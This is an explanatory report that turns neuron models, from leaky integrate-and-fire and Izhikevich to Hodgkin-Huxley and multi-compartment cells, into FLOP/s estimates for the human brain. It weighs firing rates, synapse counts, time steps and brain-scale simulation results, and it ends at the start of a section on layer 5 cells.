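# Turning neuron models into FLOP estimates for the human brain

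## What does it mean to put a FLOP cost on a neuron?

Estimates of the human brain's computing power describe how much arithmetic a computer would need to do what a brain does, or to copy how the brain does it. Scientists and engineers have published such estimates since the 1950s. AI forecasters use them to judge roughly what hardware human-level performance might require, and people who hope to copy whole brains in software use them to judge when computers will be powerful enough. The estimates differ by many powers of ten, and much of the disagreement comes from how much arithmetic each author assigns to a single neuron.

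A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. For scale, Carlsmith's 2020 review for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, puts one V100 graphics processor at about 10^14 FLOP/s and the Fugaku supercomputer at about 4×10^17 FLOP/s.

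A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. Branches called dendrites collect signals from other neurons and carry them to the cell body. A long fibre, the axon, carries the neuron's signals away and ends at synapses, the junctions with other cells. The neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, and proteins in that membrane, called ion channels, open and close to let charged atoms through. When the voltage reaches a threshold, a set of channels opens and the voltage jumps for about a millisecond. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon and can release chemicals at each synapse. The chemicals open channels in the receiving cell and push its voltage up or down a little. Modellers summarise the size of the push in one number, the synaptic weight. The neuron's firing decision is the step from all these pushes to spiking or not spiking.

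A neuron's FLOP cost is the amount of floating-point arithmetic needed to run a model of it, meaning a program that calculates the cell's outgoing spikes from its incoming ones. One model of a cell can need far more arithmetic than another model of the same cell. The neuron itself does no floating-point arithmetic, and Carlsmith says that his estimates do not depend on the brain performing anything like a FLOP.

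### From a model to a number

Nearly every estimate that starts from neurons has the same form:

FLOP/s = number of things modelled × updates per second × FLOP per update

The simulated units may be neurons, synapses, or short pieces of a neuron that each have their own voltage. How often they are updated depends on how the program schedules its work. *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, a review of simulation methods by Brette, Rudolph and colleagues, describes two families of programs. A clock-driven program recomputes every neuron at fixed intervals, called time steps. An event-driven program recomputes a neuron only when a spike arrives or leaves.

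They also give the costs. Take N neurons with p synapses each and a mean firing rate of F spikes a second. One second of brain time then contains N × p × F spikes through synapses, where a spike that reaches 10,000 synapses counts 10,000 times. A program that handles every one of them cannot do fewer operations than that, give or take a constant factor. A clock-driven program with time step dt pays

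c_U × N/dt + c_P × F × N × p

where c_U is the cost of updating one neuron and c_P the cost of delivering one spike to one synapse. Delivery is little more than adding a weight to a running value, so c_P stays small however elaborate the neuron model becomes. All the elaboration goes into c_U.

Synapses outnumber neurons by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and the neuroscientist Barak Pearlmutter told Carlsmith that the computation for firing decisions would therefore be negligible. An example from Brette and colleagues points the other way. With 10,000 synapses per neuron, a firing rate of 1 spike a second and a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, each neuron receives 10,000 spikes a second and is also updated 10,000 times a second. An update usually takes more FLOPs than delivering a spike, so the neurons probably account for most of the total. Which view is right depends on how often a model has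 to compute whether each neuron fires.

Event-driven programs avoid the idle updates, but each event requires more computation. The program must bring the neuron's state up to date, in many models recalculate when it will next fire, and keep a queue of pending events in order. It also needs an explicit solution of the neuron's equations, so it cannot exactly simulate the Hodgkin-Huxley model, the standard description of a neuron in terms of its ion channels. Some large simulations update neurons at fixed time steps but update synapses only when an event occurs.

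Counting FLOPs for a synapse only when a spike arrives relies on what Carlsmith calls the "sparse FLOPs assumption". Brette and colleagues give a mathematical reason it can hold. If the effects of many synapses decay according to the same linear law, a simulation can merge them into one total per neuron, and each spike adds the synapse's weight to that total. Some real synapses don't meet this condition, because NMDA receptors respond nonlinearly and other synapses saturate. If every synapse had to be updated at every time step, Carlsmith's estimates could rise by a few orders of magnitude.

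### How many synapses, and how often do spikes reach them?

The number of neurons is the best-established number in these estimates. Carlsmith cites 86 billion, give or take 8 billion, and most authors round it to 10^11.

Synapses are harder to count. Most estimates that Carlsmith found lie between 1,000 and 10,000 per neuron, or 10^14 to 10^15 in all. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to copy brains in software, calls knowledge of synapse numbers in different parts of the human brain surprisingly poor. The number per neuron also varies widely between regions. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) gives about 17,500 synapses per neuron in the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. For the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model based on anatomical data with 68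 billion neurons and 5.4×10^12 synapses, or about 80 per neuron (own arithmetic).

Estimates of firing rates have changed the most. Older ones were commonly 10 to 100 spikes a second (Hz). In Carlsmith's survey, Ralph Merkle's 1989 estimate assumes 10^15 synapses at 10 impulses a second, and Nick Bostrom's 1998 estimate assumes each synapse carries 100 signals a second. Carlsmith thinks 100 Hz is too high, mainly because of the energy it would require.

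Lennie estimated how many spikes the human neocortex has enough energy to fire. From its glucose consumption, he calculated that it produces 3.4×10^21 molecules a minute of ATP, which cells use for energy. About half of that powers the pumps that keep ions in balance. Holding neurons and their supporting cells at their resting voltages takes most of that half, leaving 3.9×10^20 molecules a minute for spikes. Since the pumps need about 2.2×10^9 molecules to undo the effects of one spike, and the neocortex has 1.9×10^10 neurons, the average neuron can fire 0.16 times a second.

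This rate is sensitive to its inputs because it comes from a remainder, roughly an eighth of the neocortex's energy, left after subtracting much larger amounts. If the pumps take 40% of the energy instead of half, the rate falls to 0.02 spikes a second, and if they take 60%, it rises to 0.30. The upper limit looks more reliable than the point estimate. When Lennie changed several inputs at once to lower the energy per spike and raise the energy supply, he still got only 0.94, and even on those lenient assumptions an average of 3.1 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) also concludes that cortical neurons are unlikely to average much more than one spike a second, but it reworks Lennie's calculation, so it adds no independent evidence.

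Direct recordings in living animals give a wider range of firing rates. Carlsmith cites 0.01 to 10 Hz, but warns that electrodes tend to find active cells and miss silent ones. The experts he consulted tended to use 1 to 10 Hz. He settled on 0.1 to 1 Hz and kept 10 Hz as a possibility, though it would require Lennie's estimate to be off by a factor of 10 to 100. Lennie's estimate also covers only neocortical neurons, which are about a fifth of the brain's total (own arithmetic), and some cells elsewhere fire much faster. Zanichelli and colleagues cite 20 to 100 Hz for the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum. Applying a range of 0.1 to 1 Hz to the whole brain is therefore partly an extrapolation.

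### One FLOP per spike, and the reference neuron

The simplest estimate counts one FLOP for each spike through a synapse. Carlsmith argues that, leaving learning aside, a spike matters because it raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by an amount given by the synaptic weight, which a computer can represent with one addition. No multiplication is needed, because a spike either occurs or doesn't. Artificial neural networks use two FLOP per connection, a multiplication and an addition, but the value they multiply resembles a firing rate, which represents several spikes. The comparison therefore suggests fewer than two FLOP per spike.

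Multiplying the low ends gives 10^14 synapses × 0.1 Hz = 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ends gives 10^15 × 1 Hz = 10^15 FLOP/s. Accounting for precision hardly changes these estimates. A standard FLOP works on 32-bit numbers, while the estimates Carlsmith collected for the precision of synaptic strengths and membrane voltages are mostly a handful of bits, and he guesses that 8 would be enough.

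The addition leaves out details such as how a real synapse's effect rises and decays over milliseconds. Rahul Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate includes 40 FLOP per spike to capture that time course. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for this and for anything else he may have missed, which raises the top of the range to 10^17 FLOP/s. Experts disagreed about whether the extra FLOP are necessary. Two whom he consulted thought modellers could summarise the time course easily or leave it out. Firing decisions and learning need separate estimates.

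A fixed reference neuron makes it easier to compare neuron models. The one used here has 10,000 input synapses, each receiving one spike per second at one FLOP per spike, so it requires 10^4 FLOP/s. Any other model's multiplier is its FLOP/s divided by 10^4. Max Tegmark's 2017 estimate, which Carlsmith quotes, amounts to 10^11 reference neurons, or 10^15 FLOP/s. This total is generous because it assumes cerebellar cells have a hundred times as many synapses as they appear to have.

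Some authors quote a cost per spike instead of a cost per second. The conversion is

FLOP per output spike = FLOP/s ÷ output firing rate

so a reference neuron that fires once a second costs 10^4 FLOP per output spike. The same neuron costs one FLOP per input spike, and a reader who mistakes one kind of figure for the other will be wrong by a factor of 10,000. The table shows how the quantities line up for neurons of increasing cost (own arithmetic throughout).

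| Cost of one neuron (FLOP/s) | Multiplier | FLOP per output spike at 1 Hz | FLOP per output spike at 0.1 Hz | 10^11 such neurons (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 1 | 10^4 | 10^5 | 10^15 |
| 10^6 | 10^2 | 10^6 | 10^7 | 10^17 |
| 10^8 | 10^4 | 10^8 | 10^9 | 10^19 |
| 10^10 | 10^6 | 10^10 | 10^11 | 10^21 |

The two middle columns differ because the table holds FLOPs per second fixed while the output rate falls. This suits a clock-driven model, which does nearly the same computation whether or not the cell fires. In an event-driven model of a whole network, slower firing also means fewer incoming spikes, so FLOPs per second fall along with the output rate, and the number of FLOPs per output spike stays roughly constant.

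### Enough for the tasks, enough to emulate, or the least possible

A total in FLOP/s can be the answer to quite different questions. Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for any cognitive task a human brain can perform, such as reviewing a scientific paper within a week. He calls a program that replicates the brain's performance a task-functional model. Only its inputs and outputs count, so it may work nothing like a brain internally. He doesn't ask whether it would be conscious or the same person as a particular human.

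Emulation is a stricter standard, which Zanichelli and colleagues take from the 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. An emulation must match a brain's outputs by reproducing its internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. They contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer's style well. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the language model would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The number of FLOPs an emulation needs depends heavily on the chosen level of detail, because modeling individual molecules takes far more computation than modeling spikes.

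Showing that a FLOP budget is enough to match the brain doesn't show that it is the minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only example is an old bridge across the same river. Counting the old bridge's bricks can show that 100,000 are enough, but not how few would do. Paul Christiano, one of his advisers, expected the brain's methods to be close to the most efficient possible for at least some tasks. If so, brain data would be better evidence about the minimum, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

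A faithful emulation of the brain would perform the brain's tasks, so the number of FLOPs it needs is an upper bound on the minimum those tasks require. Any other FLOP budget sufficient for the tasks is also an upper bound on that minimum. If emulation needs many FLOPs, that is not evidence that the tasks do.

Many authors speak instead of the computing power "equivalent" to a brain. Carlsmith doubts that this phrase has a definite meaning without further conditions, just as no particular number of bricks is equivalent to a steel bridge. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which measures the computing capacity of civilisations in brain-equivalents, uses 10^16 FLOP/s per brain, with a range of 10^15 to 10^17. It presents the figure as a convenient unit and explicitly does not claim that this much computing would reproduce a mind.

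### What FLOP/s leaves out

A computer also has to store the state of the model and move data between its parts. Carlsmith assumes that memory and communication are always ample, and he warns that his totals therefore cannot show which actual machines would suffice. Memory can be a serious constraint in practice. Carlsmith reports that Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a very large brain simulation, lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synaptic weights and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

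Zanichelli and colleagues say that memory capacity and the speed of links between processors limit mammal-scale brain simulations more than processing speed does. They estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes about 10^14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single Blackwell Ultra graphics processor can do the arithmetic fast enough, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory.

The cerebellum model with 68 billion neurons shows how far a FLOP count can differ from the computing capacity used by a working simulation. It ran on Japan's K computer, which could perform about 10^16 FLOP/s, and took 578 seconds to simulate one second of brain time. At full capacity, the machine could have performed about 6×10^18 FLOP in those 578 seconds. Counting one FLOP per spike, even with 10 spikes a second through every synapse, gives about 5×10^13 FLOP for the same second of brain time (own arithmetic).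 Part of the gap is extra arithmetic, because the model's synapses and neurons are more elaborate than a single addition, and part is time the processors spent waiting for data. We can't tell how large each part is from the running time alone.

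## How many operations does a point neuron need?

A point neuron model treats the whole cell as one electrical unit with a single voltage. It has no dendrites, so the effects of all its synapses enter as one input current. *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004) gives operation counts for eleven such models. Among them, the leaky integrate-and-fire model needs about 5 FLOP for each simulated millisecond, Izhikevich's own model needs 13, and the Hodgkin-Huxley model needs 1,200.

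### Three sets of equations

The leaky integrate-and-fire model has one equation and one rule:

τ dV/dt = RI − V

if V ≥ V_th, record a spike and set V back to 0

V is the membrane voltage measured from its resting level, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. Input current raises V, and when V reaches the threshold V_th, the program records a spike and resets V without modeling the spike's shape.

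The Izhikevich model, from 2003, adds a second variable:

dV/dt = 0.04V² + 5V + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bV − u)

if V ≥ 30, set V to c and add d to u

Here V is in millivolts and time is in milliseconds. The squared term makes the voltage rise sharply once it passes a certain point, so the model produces the rising part of a spike by itself. The spike peaks at 30 mV. The recovery variable u pulls the voltage back down and represents the combined effect of several ion channels. Modellers imitate different types of cell by changing the constants a, b, c and d.

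Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published their model in 1952. Griffin, Jungpaibul and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Fast Time Scales of the Hodgkin-Huxley Neuron Model*, give it in a form equivalent to this:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

dx/dt = α_x(V)(1 − x) − β_x(V)x, for x = m, h and n

C is the membrane's capacitance. The three subtracted terms are the sodium, potassium and leak currents. Each g is a maximum conductance, and each E is the voltage at which the corresponding current stops. The variables m, h and n describe how far the channels have opened or shut down. They change at rates α and β, which depend on the voltage through exponentials; for example, β_m = 4e^(−(V + 65)/18). Each of the six rates contains one exponential, so every update contains six.

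### Counting one update

The simplest way to run such equations on a computer is the forward Euler method, which calculates each variable's rate of change, multiplies it by the time step, and adds the result to the old value. With a time step of 1 ms, the multiplication is unnecessary because the equations measure time in milliseconds. One update of the Izhikevich model then looks like this (own arithmetic):

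| Part of the update | Operations | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 × V × V | two multiplications | 2 |
| 5 × V | one multiplication | 1 |
| V + 0.04V² + 5V + 140 − u + I | five additions or subtractions | 5 |
| a × (b × V − u) | two multiplications, one subtraction | 3 |
| add the result to u | one addition | 1 |
| is V at least 30? | one comparison | 1 |
| Total | | 13 |

Izhikevich gives a total of 13 operations without itemising them, and this breakdown reproduces his total if the comparison counts as an operation. Merging V + 5V into 6V and factoring out V reduces the count to 11, while using any time step other than 1 ms adds two multiplications (own arithmetic).

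For the leaky integrate-and-fire model he counts four arithmetic operations and one comparison, also with a 1 ms step. For Hodgkin-Huxley he counts 120 operations per step, assuming that each exponential takes ten. The equations above give a similar total of about 116 (own arithmetic): about 20 ordinary operations for the six rates, 18 for the three channel variables, 18 for the voltage and 60 for the six exponentials. So about half of the operations in a Hodgkin-Huxley update come from the assumed ten per exponential. Hodgkin and Huxley suggested storing the rates in tables, which would avoid most of these operations.

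Izhikevich uses a 0.1 ms time step for the Hodgkin-Huxley model, so 120 operations per update become 1,200 per simulated millisecond. Griffin and colleagues quote the resulting ratio between Hodgkin-Huxley and integrate-and-fire as about 240. Heavier arithmetic accounts for a factor of 24 and the shorter time step for a factor of 10 (own arithmetic).

### From milliseconds to a whole brain

The next table converts Izhikevich's operation counts per millisecond into FLOP/s, the unit used for the reference neuron. The reference neuron needs 10^4 FLOP/s for its synaptic input alone, and the last column adds this amount to each model's own FLOP/s. All figures except Izhikevich's counts are this report's own calculations.

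| Model | FLOP per ms | FLOP/s per neuron | Multiplier | 10^11 neurons (FLOP/s) | Multiplier with synaptic input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 5 | 5×10^3 | 0.5 | 5×10^14 | 1.5 |
| Integrate-and-fire with adaptation | 10 | 10^4 | 1 | 10^15 | 2 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1.3×10^4 | 1.3 | 1.3×10^15 | 2.3 |
| Wilson | 180 | 1.8×10^5 | 18 | 1.8×10^16 | 19 |
| Morris-Lecar | 600 | 6×10^5 | 60 | 6×10^16 | 61 |
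| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1,200 | 1.2×10^6 | 120 | 1.2×10^17 | 121 |

In models that need few operations, updating the neuron takes about as many operations as adding up its synaptic inputs, but in the Hodgkin-Huxley model those additions are less than 1% of the total. Carlsmith draws on these counts to estimate how much computation firing decisions require.

Izhikevich scored each model on 20 firing behaviours that biologists see when they inject simple pulses of current into real cells, such as firing in bursts, slowing down under steady input (adaptation), and firing when an inhibitory input ends. The leaky integrate-and-fire model needs the fewest operations but can reproduce very few of these behaviours, and Izhikevich recommends against using it for anything except mathematical proofs. His own model can reproduce all 20. So can Hodgkin-Huxley, in his view, with suitable constants, and so can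 Hugh Wilson's model, which replaces the exponentials with polynomials and needs about a seventh as many operations as Hodgkin-Huxley.

He was comparing his own model with its competitors, and he chose the list of behaviours. More importantly for brain estimates, the list shows what single cells can do under artificial stimulation, not which of these behaviours a brain needs to perform its tasks. If the brain can do without bursting, 5 FLOP per millisecond might be enough, and if it can't, the model on his list that reproduces bursting with the fewest operations would need only two or three times as many.

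### What the counts leave out

All these counts exclude the operations needed to compute the input current I. In a network, I also has to be computed, and the reference neuron's method of one addition per incoming spike takes the fewest operations.

Letting synaptic effects fade over time takes more operations, even when a program can merge the synapses into one running total for excitation and another for inhibition. At each step, the program shrinks each total, multiplies it by the difference between the present voltage and the voltage those synapses push the cell toward, and adds the result to I. This takes about 8 FLOP per step, more than the entire integrate-and-fire update. An Izhikevich neuron with both totals and 10,000 synapses at one spike a second would need 13 + 8 + 10 = 31 FLOP per millisecond, for a multiplier of about 3 (own arithmetic).

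The counts also exclude learning, transmission delays, random failures of synapses, and everything a computer does besides arithmetic. Izhikevich reports that he ran 1,000 of his neurons, each connected to all the others, in real time on a desktop computer with a 1 GHz processor. The neuron updates in that network come to 1.3×10^7 FLOP/s, about 1% of what the processor could do at one operation per clock cycle (own arithmetic). Simulating the million synapses used part of the remaining capacity. Much of the remainder was probably MATLAB overhead, because he adds that a C version could run twenty times faster.

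### Is a 1 ms step accurate enough?

The counts also depend on how small the time step must be to give usable answers. In *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models* (2014), Skocik and Long solved the three main models with three numerical methods and compared how many computations each needed at the time steps where the solutions became accurate. Integrate-and-fire still needed the fewest, and Hodgkin-Huxley and Izhikevich needed about as many as each other.

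Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2017), in *How the Accuracy and Computational Cost of Spiking Neuron Simulation are Affected*, describe Skocik and Long's design in more detail and extend it. Skocik and Long drove each neuron with a constant current, tried five time steps, and judged accuracy from the voltage error over a single spike and from the firing frequency. They stored the Hodgkin-Huxley rates in tables, which makes that model look somewhat more efficient. The 2017 study kept the constant current and the five time steps, from 0.0001 to 1 ms, but ran Hodgkin-Huxley both with and without tables. It compared each run with a very fine solution of the same equations and recorded processor time instead of counting FLOPs.

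Their main measure of spike timing is a coincidence factor. It counts the spikes in the test run that fall within 2 ms of a spike in the reference run, subtracts the number expected by chance, and scales the result so that perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. For each model, they picked the method and time step with the best combined score for computation, spike timing and voltage. All of the models did best on average with a time step of 0.01 ms, but the Izhikevich model also needed the fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which takes more computation because it evaluates the equations four times per step.

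The table shows what those choices imply. The processor times are for simulating 100 ms at a firing rate of about 70 Hz, and the FLOP figures are this report's own calculations.

| Model and solver, 0.01 ms step | Processor time (s) | FLOP per step | FLOP/s per neuron | Multiplier | 10^11 neurons (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire, exponential Euler | 0.0045 | 5 | 5×10^5 | 50 | 5×10^16 |
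| Izhikevich, Runge-Kutta | 0.022 | 65 | 6.5×10^6 | 650 | 6.5×10^17 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, forward Euler | 0.031 | 120 | 1.2×10^7 | 1,200 | 1.2×10^18 |

Across all the paper's tests, Hodgkin-Huxley took only 24 to 40% more processor time than Izhikevich, whereas the 2004 FLOP counts put the ratio at about 92. The paper treats this discrepancy as evidence against counting FLOPs, but most of it comes from changes in the time step and solver. These changes raised the Izhikevich figure of 13 by a factor of 500 and the Hodgkin-Huxley figure by a factor of 10, so the FLOP counts at the new settings differ by a factor of only about 2.

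The 1 ms step performs badly by this standard. With forward Euler, the Izhikevich model fired 9 spikes in 100 ms where the reference solution had 11, and its coincidence factor was 0.32. Moslem Heidarpur, of the University of Windsor, found that the step at which the model becomes unstable is an exponential function of the input current, so a step that works for a weak input may fail for a strong one. Hodgkin-Huxley works with coarser steps than the table suggests. In one of the 2017 comparisons, its spikes stayed almost exactly on time for a full second using forward Euler with 0.05 ms steps, while the Izhikevich model drifted visibly. At 0.05 ms, Hodgkin-Huxley needs 2.4×10^6 FLOP/s, just twice the 2004 figure (own arithmetic).

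The Izhikevich model may not need a time step as short as 0.01 ms. With Runge-Kutta at 0.1 ms, it still matched every reference spike over 100 ms and took a tenth of the processor time. This saving had little effect on the combined score because processor time is scored relative to an extremely slow reference run. The processor-time score rose only from 0.9915 to 0.9991. Using the 0.1 ms setting would lower the model's multiplier to about 65 (own arithmetic).

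The processor times are also distorted because the tests ran in Python, which takes far longer to handle each instruction than to do the arithmetic in it. With forward Euler at 0.01 ms, one integrate-and-fire step took about 1,700 clock cycles for five operations (own arithmetic). An exponential therefore probably takes little more time than an addition, which favors Hodgkin-Huxley in the comparison. An efficient program would show different ratios between the models' processor times.

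### The reversed ranking

The strongest claim against the 2004 counts comes from Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2020). In *On the accuracy and computational cost of spiking neuron implementation*, they added tests with random input current and tests that favoured either accuracy or low computational demand. They report that Hodgkin-Huxley without tables is in general the most accurate, least computationally demanding and most efficient model, and that the Izhikevich model is the most demanding and least efficient. They conclude that FLOPs are a theoretical indicator of computational demand, not a practical one.

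"Least expensive" may not mean fastest here, because the 2020 study compares the models on normalised scales. In the 2017 version of the method, each model's cost score depends on how much faster it runs than its own reference solution. The Hodgkin-Huxley reference is slow, so at the settings in the table above, Hodgkin-Huxley gets a better cost score than Izhikevich (0.9971 against 0.9915), although it used about 40% more processor time. If the 2020 metric works the same way, a model can rank as "least expensive" while taking the longest to run. The models' efficiency scores were also very close in 2017, with averages between 0.866 and 0.872.

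So the reversal gives little reason to think that a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron needs fewer FLOPs than an Izhikevich neuron. There is better support for the earlier, more modest result that their FLOP counts are much closer when each model's equations must be solved precisely.

Tests on a different simulator also suggest that the choice between these two models can matter little in practice. *Simulation Neurotechnologies for Advancing Brain Research* (2016) describes tests of networks of 500 to 100,000 cells, in which Izhikevich neurons ran only slightly faster than Hodgkin-Huxley point neurons. Griffin and colleagues think the time step is now the more serious problem. Extra processors can divide up the neurons, but they can't compute the next millisecond until the current one is finished. Using longer steps between spikes helps when simulating a single neuron, but in a large network some cell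 is nearly always spiking. Griffin and colleagues' remedy is to reset the Hodgkin-Huxley variables as soon as the voltage passes −35 mV, which skips the fastest part of the spike and cuts the steepest voltage change by a factor of about 3.4. They suggest this would permit longer steps, but they haven't measured how much computation it would save.

Whether a brain estimate should use a multiplier of 1.3 or 650 for the Izhikevich model depends on what the model has to match. The 2014 and 2017 critiques both measure agreement with an exact solution of the model's equations. Those equations are only a rough description of a neuron, so a modeller could instead treat the 1 ms version as a model in its own right and fit its constants directly to a real cell, which the critiques' tests don't rule out. The tests also used firing rates of 70 to 120 Hz. The Izhikevich model picks up a timing error at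 every reset, so cells firing about once a second would accumulate errors much more slowly. Modellers have less freedom with Hodgkin-Huxley, because its variables are supposed to describe actual channels, but the number of operations it needs also varies less.

### How well do point neurons predict real spikes?

A comparison with living cells is a better test than a comparison with exact equations. An experimenter injects a fluctuating current into a neuron through an electrode at the cell body and records the spikes. A modeller fits a point neuron to part of the recording, feeds it the current from the rest, and checks how many of the predicted spikes fall close to recorded ones. The coincidence factor described above can measure this match too. The cell's own repeatability limits the score, which usually can't reach 1 because a neuron that receives the same current twice doesn't fire at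 exactly the same times.

*Integrate-and-Fire models with adaptation are good enough* (Jolivet, Rauch and colleagues, 2005) bases the conclusion in its title on tests of how well simple models predict spike times under random current injection. Naud and Gerstner, in *The Performance (and Limits) of Simple Neuron Models*, hold that relating neurons to computation or coding doesn't require every detail of ion flow and protein interaction. Models of this family, fitted to pyramidal cells (the main excitatory cells of the cortex), can come reasonably close to the ceiling. By Izhikevich's count, an integrate-and-fire neuron with adaptation takes 10 FLOP per millisecond, a multiplier of 1. Even with steps of 0.1 ms, the multiplier would be only about 10 (own arithmetic). If predicting spike times were enough, a brain estimate wouldn't need Hodgkin-Huxley detail.

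However, the test is easier than the job a neuron does in the brain. The current is injected at the cell body, where it determines whether the neuron fires, and its value is known at each moment, so it can be used directly as the input I in a point neuron's equations. In a living brain, the input comes through thousands of synapses spread over the dendrites, where signals weaken on their way to the cell body and neighbouring synapses can affect one another. Because the experiment bypasses the dendrites, a good score supports using a model with few operations for the last step, from total current to spikes, but doesn't show how many operations it takes to compute the total current. The score also comes from a model fitted to one cell, so it provides little evidence about how errors would build up when billions of such models drive one another.

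### Checking the counts against brain-scale runs

Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain now exist, so we can compare theoretical operation counts with real machines. *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024) describes a 2024 simulation by Wenlian Lu and colleagues. It had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and it ran on more than 14,000 graphics processors in 3,500 computers. All the neurons used the same simplified model. Lu's team fitted the simulation to brain scans of people at rest and during a visual task.

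Wang and Aimone say that the run used roughly a tenth of the FLOP/s of an exascale machine, or about 10^17 FLOP/s. Counting the models' operations gives far lower figures. At one spike a second, 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and their synapses need about 5×10^14 FLOP/s, and the same number of Izhikevich neurons needs about 1.2×10^15, so the machine had roughly 90 to 200 times the capacity that these counts require (own arithmetic). The true gap may be larger, because Wang and Aimone don't give the ratio of running time to simulated time. If the run was ten times slower than real time, for example, each simulated second would have used ten times as much capacity.

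The neurons in this run were much simpler than Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, so the 10^17 doesn't support that model, even though 86 billion Hodgkin-Huxley neurons would need about that much. A more likely explanation for the figure is that the processors spent most of their time waiting for data. Wang and Aimone say that sending spikes between processors quickly becomes more demanding than updating neurons, and much of Lu's engineering went into reducing that traffic. Processors exchanged spikes directly within a local group, while a bridge computer forwarded messages between groups, and the software overlapped sending, computing and receiving where it could.

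The number of neurons is also a poor guide to the size of such a run. Lu's network had about 560 synapses per neuron, against 10,000 for the reference neuron (own arithmetic). Wang and Aimone say it captured about a tenth of the brain's synapses, but their own figure of 10^15 synapses for the brain would make it closer to a twentieth. They also cite a 2009 simulation by Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan and colleagues with 10^9 neurons and 10^13 synapses. It had 1/86 as many neurons as Lu's network but about a fifth as many synapses, and it averaged 10,000 synapses per neuron, the same as the reference neuron. With Izhikevich neurons firing once a second, a network of that size would need about 2×10^13 FLOP/s (own arithmetic).

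Wang and Aimone infer that today's largest computers are in the right range for a simulation that includes every synapse. Their chart plots the estimated FLOP for one second of neural activity, with separate curves for neurons and synapses, on a scale from 10^9 to 10^27. The estimates first rise with network size, up to that of the human brain. They then rise further at constant size as the model gains synapses that fail at random, continual learning and dendrites, and may end up far beyond the range of conventional supercomputers. Wang and Aimone call this part speculative. They think learning and dendrites could eventually make neurons, rather than synapses, account for most of the FLOP.

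## What does a neuron with many compartments cost?

A compartment model includes the dendrites that a point neuron leaves out. It divides the branching tree into short pieces, each with its own voltage and ion channels, and current flows between neighbouring pieces. For one large cortical cell with about 200 pieces, a step-by-step count gives roughly 2×10^9 FLOP/s, about 1,700 times the figure for a single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, so 10^11 such cells would need 2×10^20 FLOP/s (own arithmetic). Carlsmith gives a far higher figure for this kind of model, 10^24 FLOP/s for the brain. Most of the gap comes from treating a difference in running time as a difference in the amount of arithmetic.

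### Cutting a tree into compartments

A dendrite is a thin tube of salty fluid inside a leaky membrane. Some of the current that enters at one point leaks out and the rest flows along the tube, so the voltage differs from place to place. In the early 1960s Wilfrid Rall used the theory of electrical cables to describe dendrites and, as Ben-Shalom et al. recount, showed how to connect separate compartments into a branched neuron. If a compartment is short enough, the voltage hardly varies within it, so one number can represent that voltage. Erik De Schutter, a modeller whom Carlsmith consulted, said that compartments in older models of this kind were typically tens of microns long.

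The voltage of compartment i follows an equation like the Hodgkin-Huxley one, with an extra term for its neighbours:

C_i dV_i/dt = I_syn − Σ_k g_k m_k^x h_k^y (V_i − E_k) + Σ_j (V_j − V_i)/R_ij

I_syn is the current from the synapses on compartment i. The first sum covers the compartment's ion channels, with m and h as in the Hodgkin-Huxley model and powers x and y that vary by channel. The second sum covers the compartments j that touch compartment i, and R_ij is the resistance of the fluid between them. At every time step, the program updates the channel variables, computes the currents from them, and finds the new voltages.

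Finding the voltages is harder than in a point neuron, because neighbouring compartments exchange current very quickly. The forward Euler method becomes unstable when the time step exceeds about 2R_aC_mL²/d, where R_a is the resistivity of the fluid, C_m the membrane's capacitance per unit area, L the length of a compartment and d its diameter. *Models of Neocortical Layer 5b Pyramidal Cells* (Hay, Hill and colleagues, 2011) uses 100 Ω·cm for R_a and 2 µF/cm² for the C_m of dendrites. With those values, a 20 µm compartment in a dendrite 1 µm thick allows steps of at most 0.016 ms (own arithmetic). Halving the length of the compartments cuts the limit to 0.004 ms. The simulation would then have twice as many compartments and need four times as many steps, so it would take eight times as many FLOPs.

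Simulators avoid this with implicit methods, which calculate each compartment's new voltage from its neighbours' new voltages instead of their old ones. Only the channels then limit the length of the step. But each step requires solving N equations in N unknowns, and the work this takes grows as N³ if the equations have no special structure.

On a tree, the work of solving the equations grows only as N, because a tree has no loops and each compartment has exactly one neighbour on the path to the cell body. The program starts at the tips and eliminates one compartment at a time until only the cell body's equation is left, with one unknown. It solves that equation, then works back outwards to fill in the other voltages. Setting up the equations and making both passes takes about 16 FLOP per compartment (own arithmetic), however large the tree is. The channel calculations for each compartment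 don't depend on the tree's size either, so doubling the number of compartments roughly doubles the total. The doubling is only approximate because some parts of a cell have many more kinds of channel than others.

### Why the layer 5 cell has so many channels

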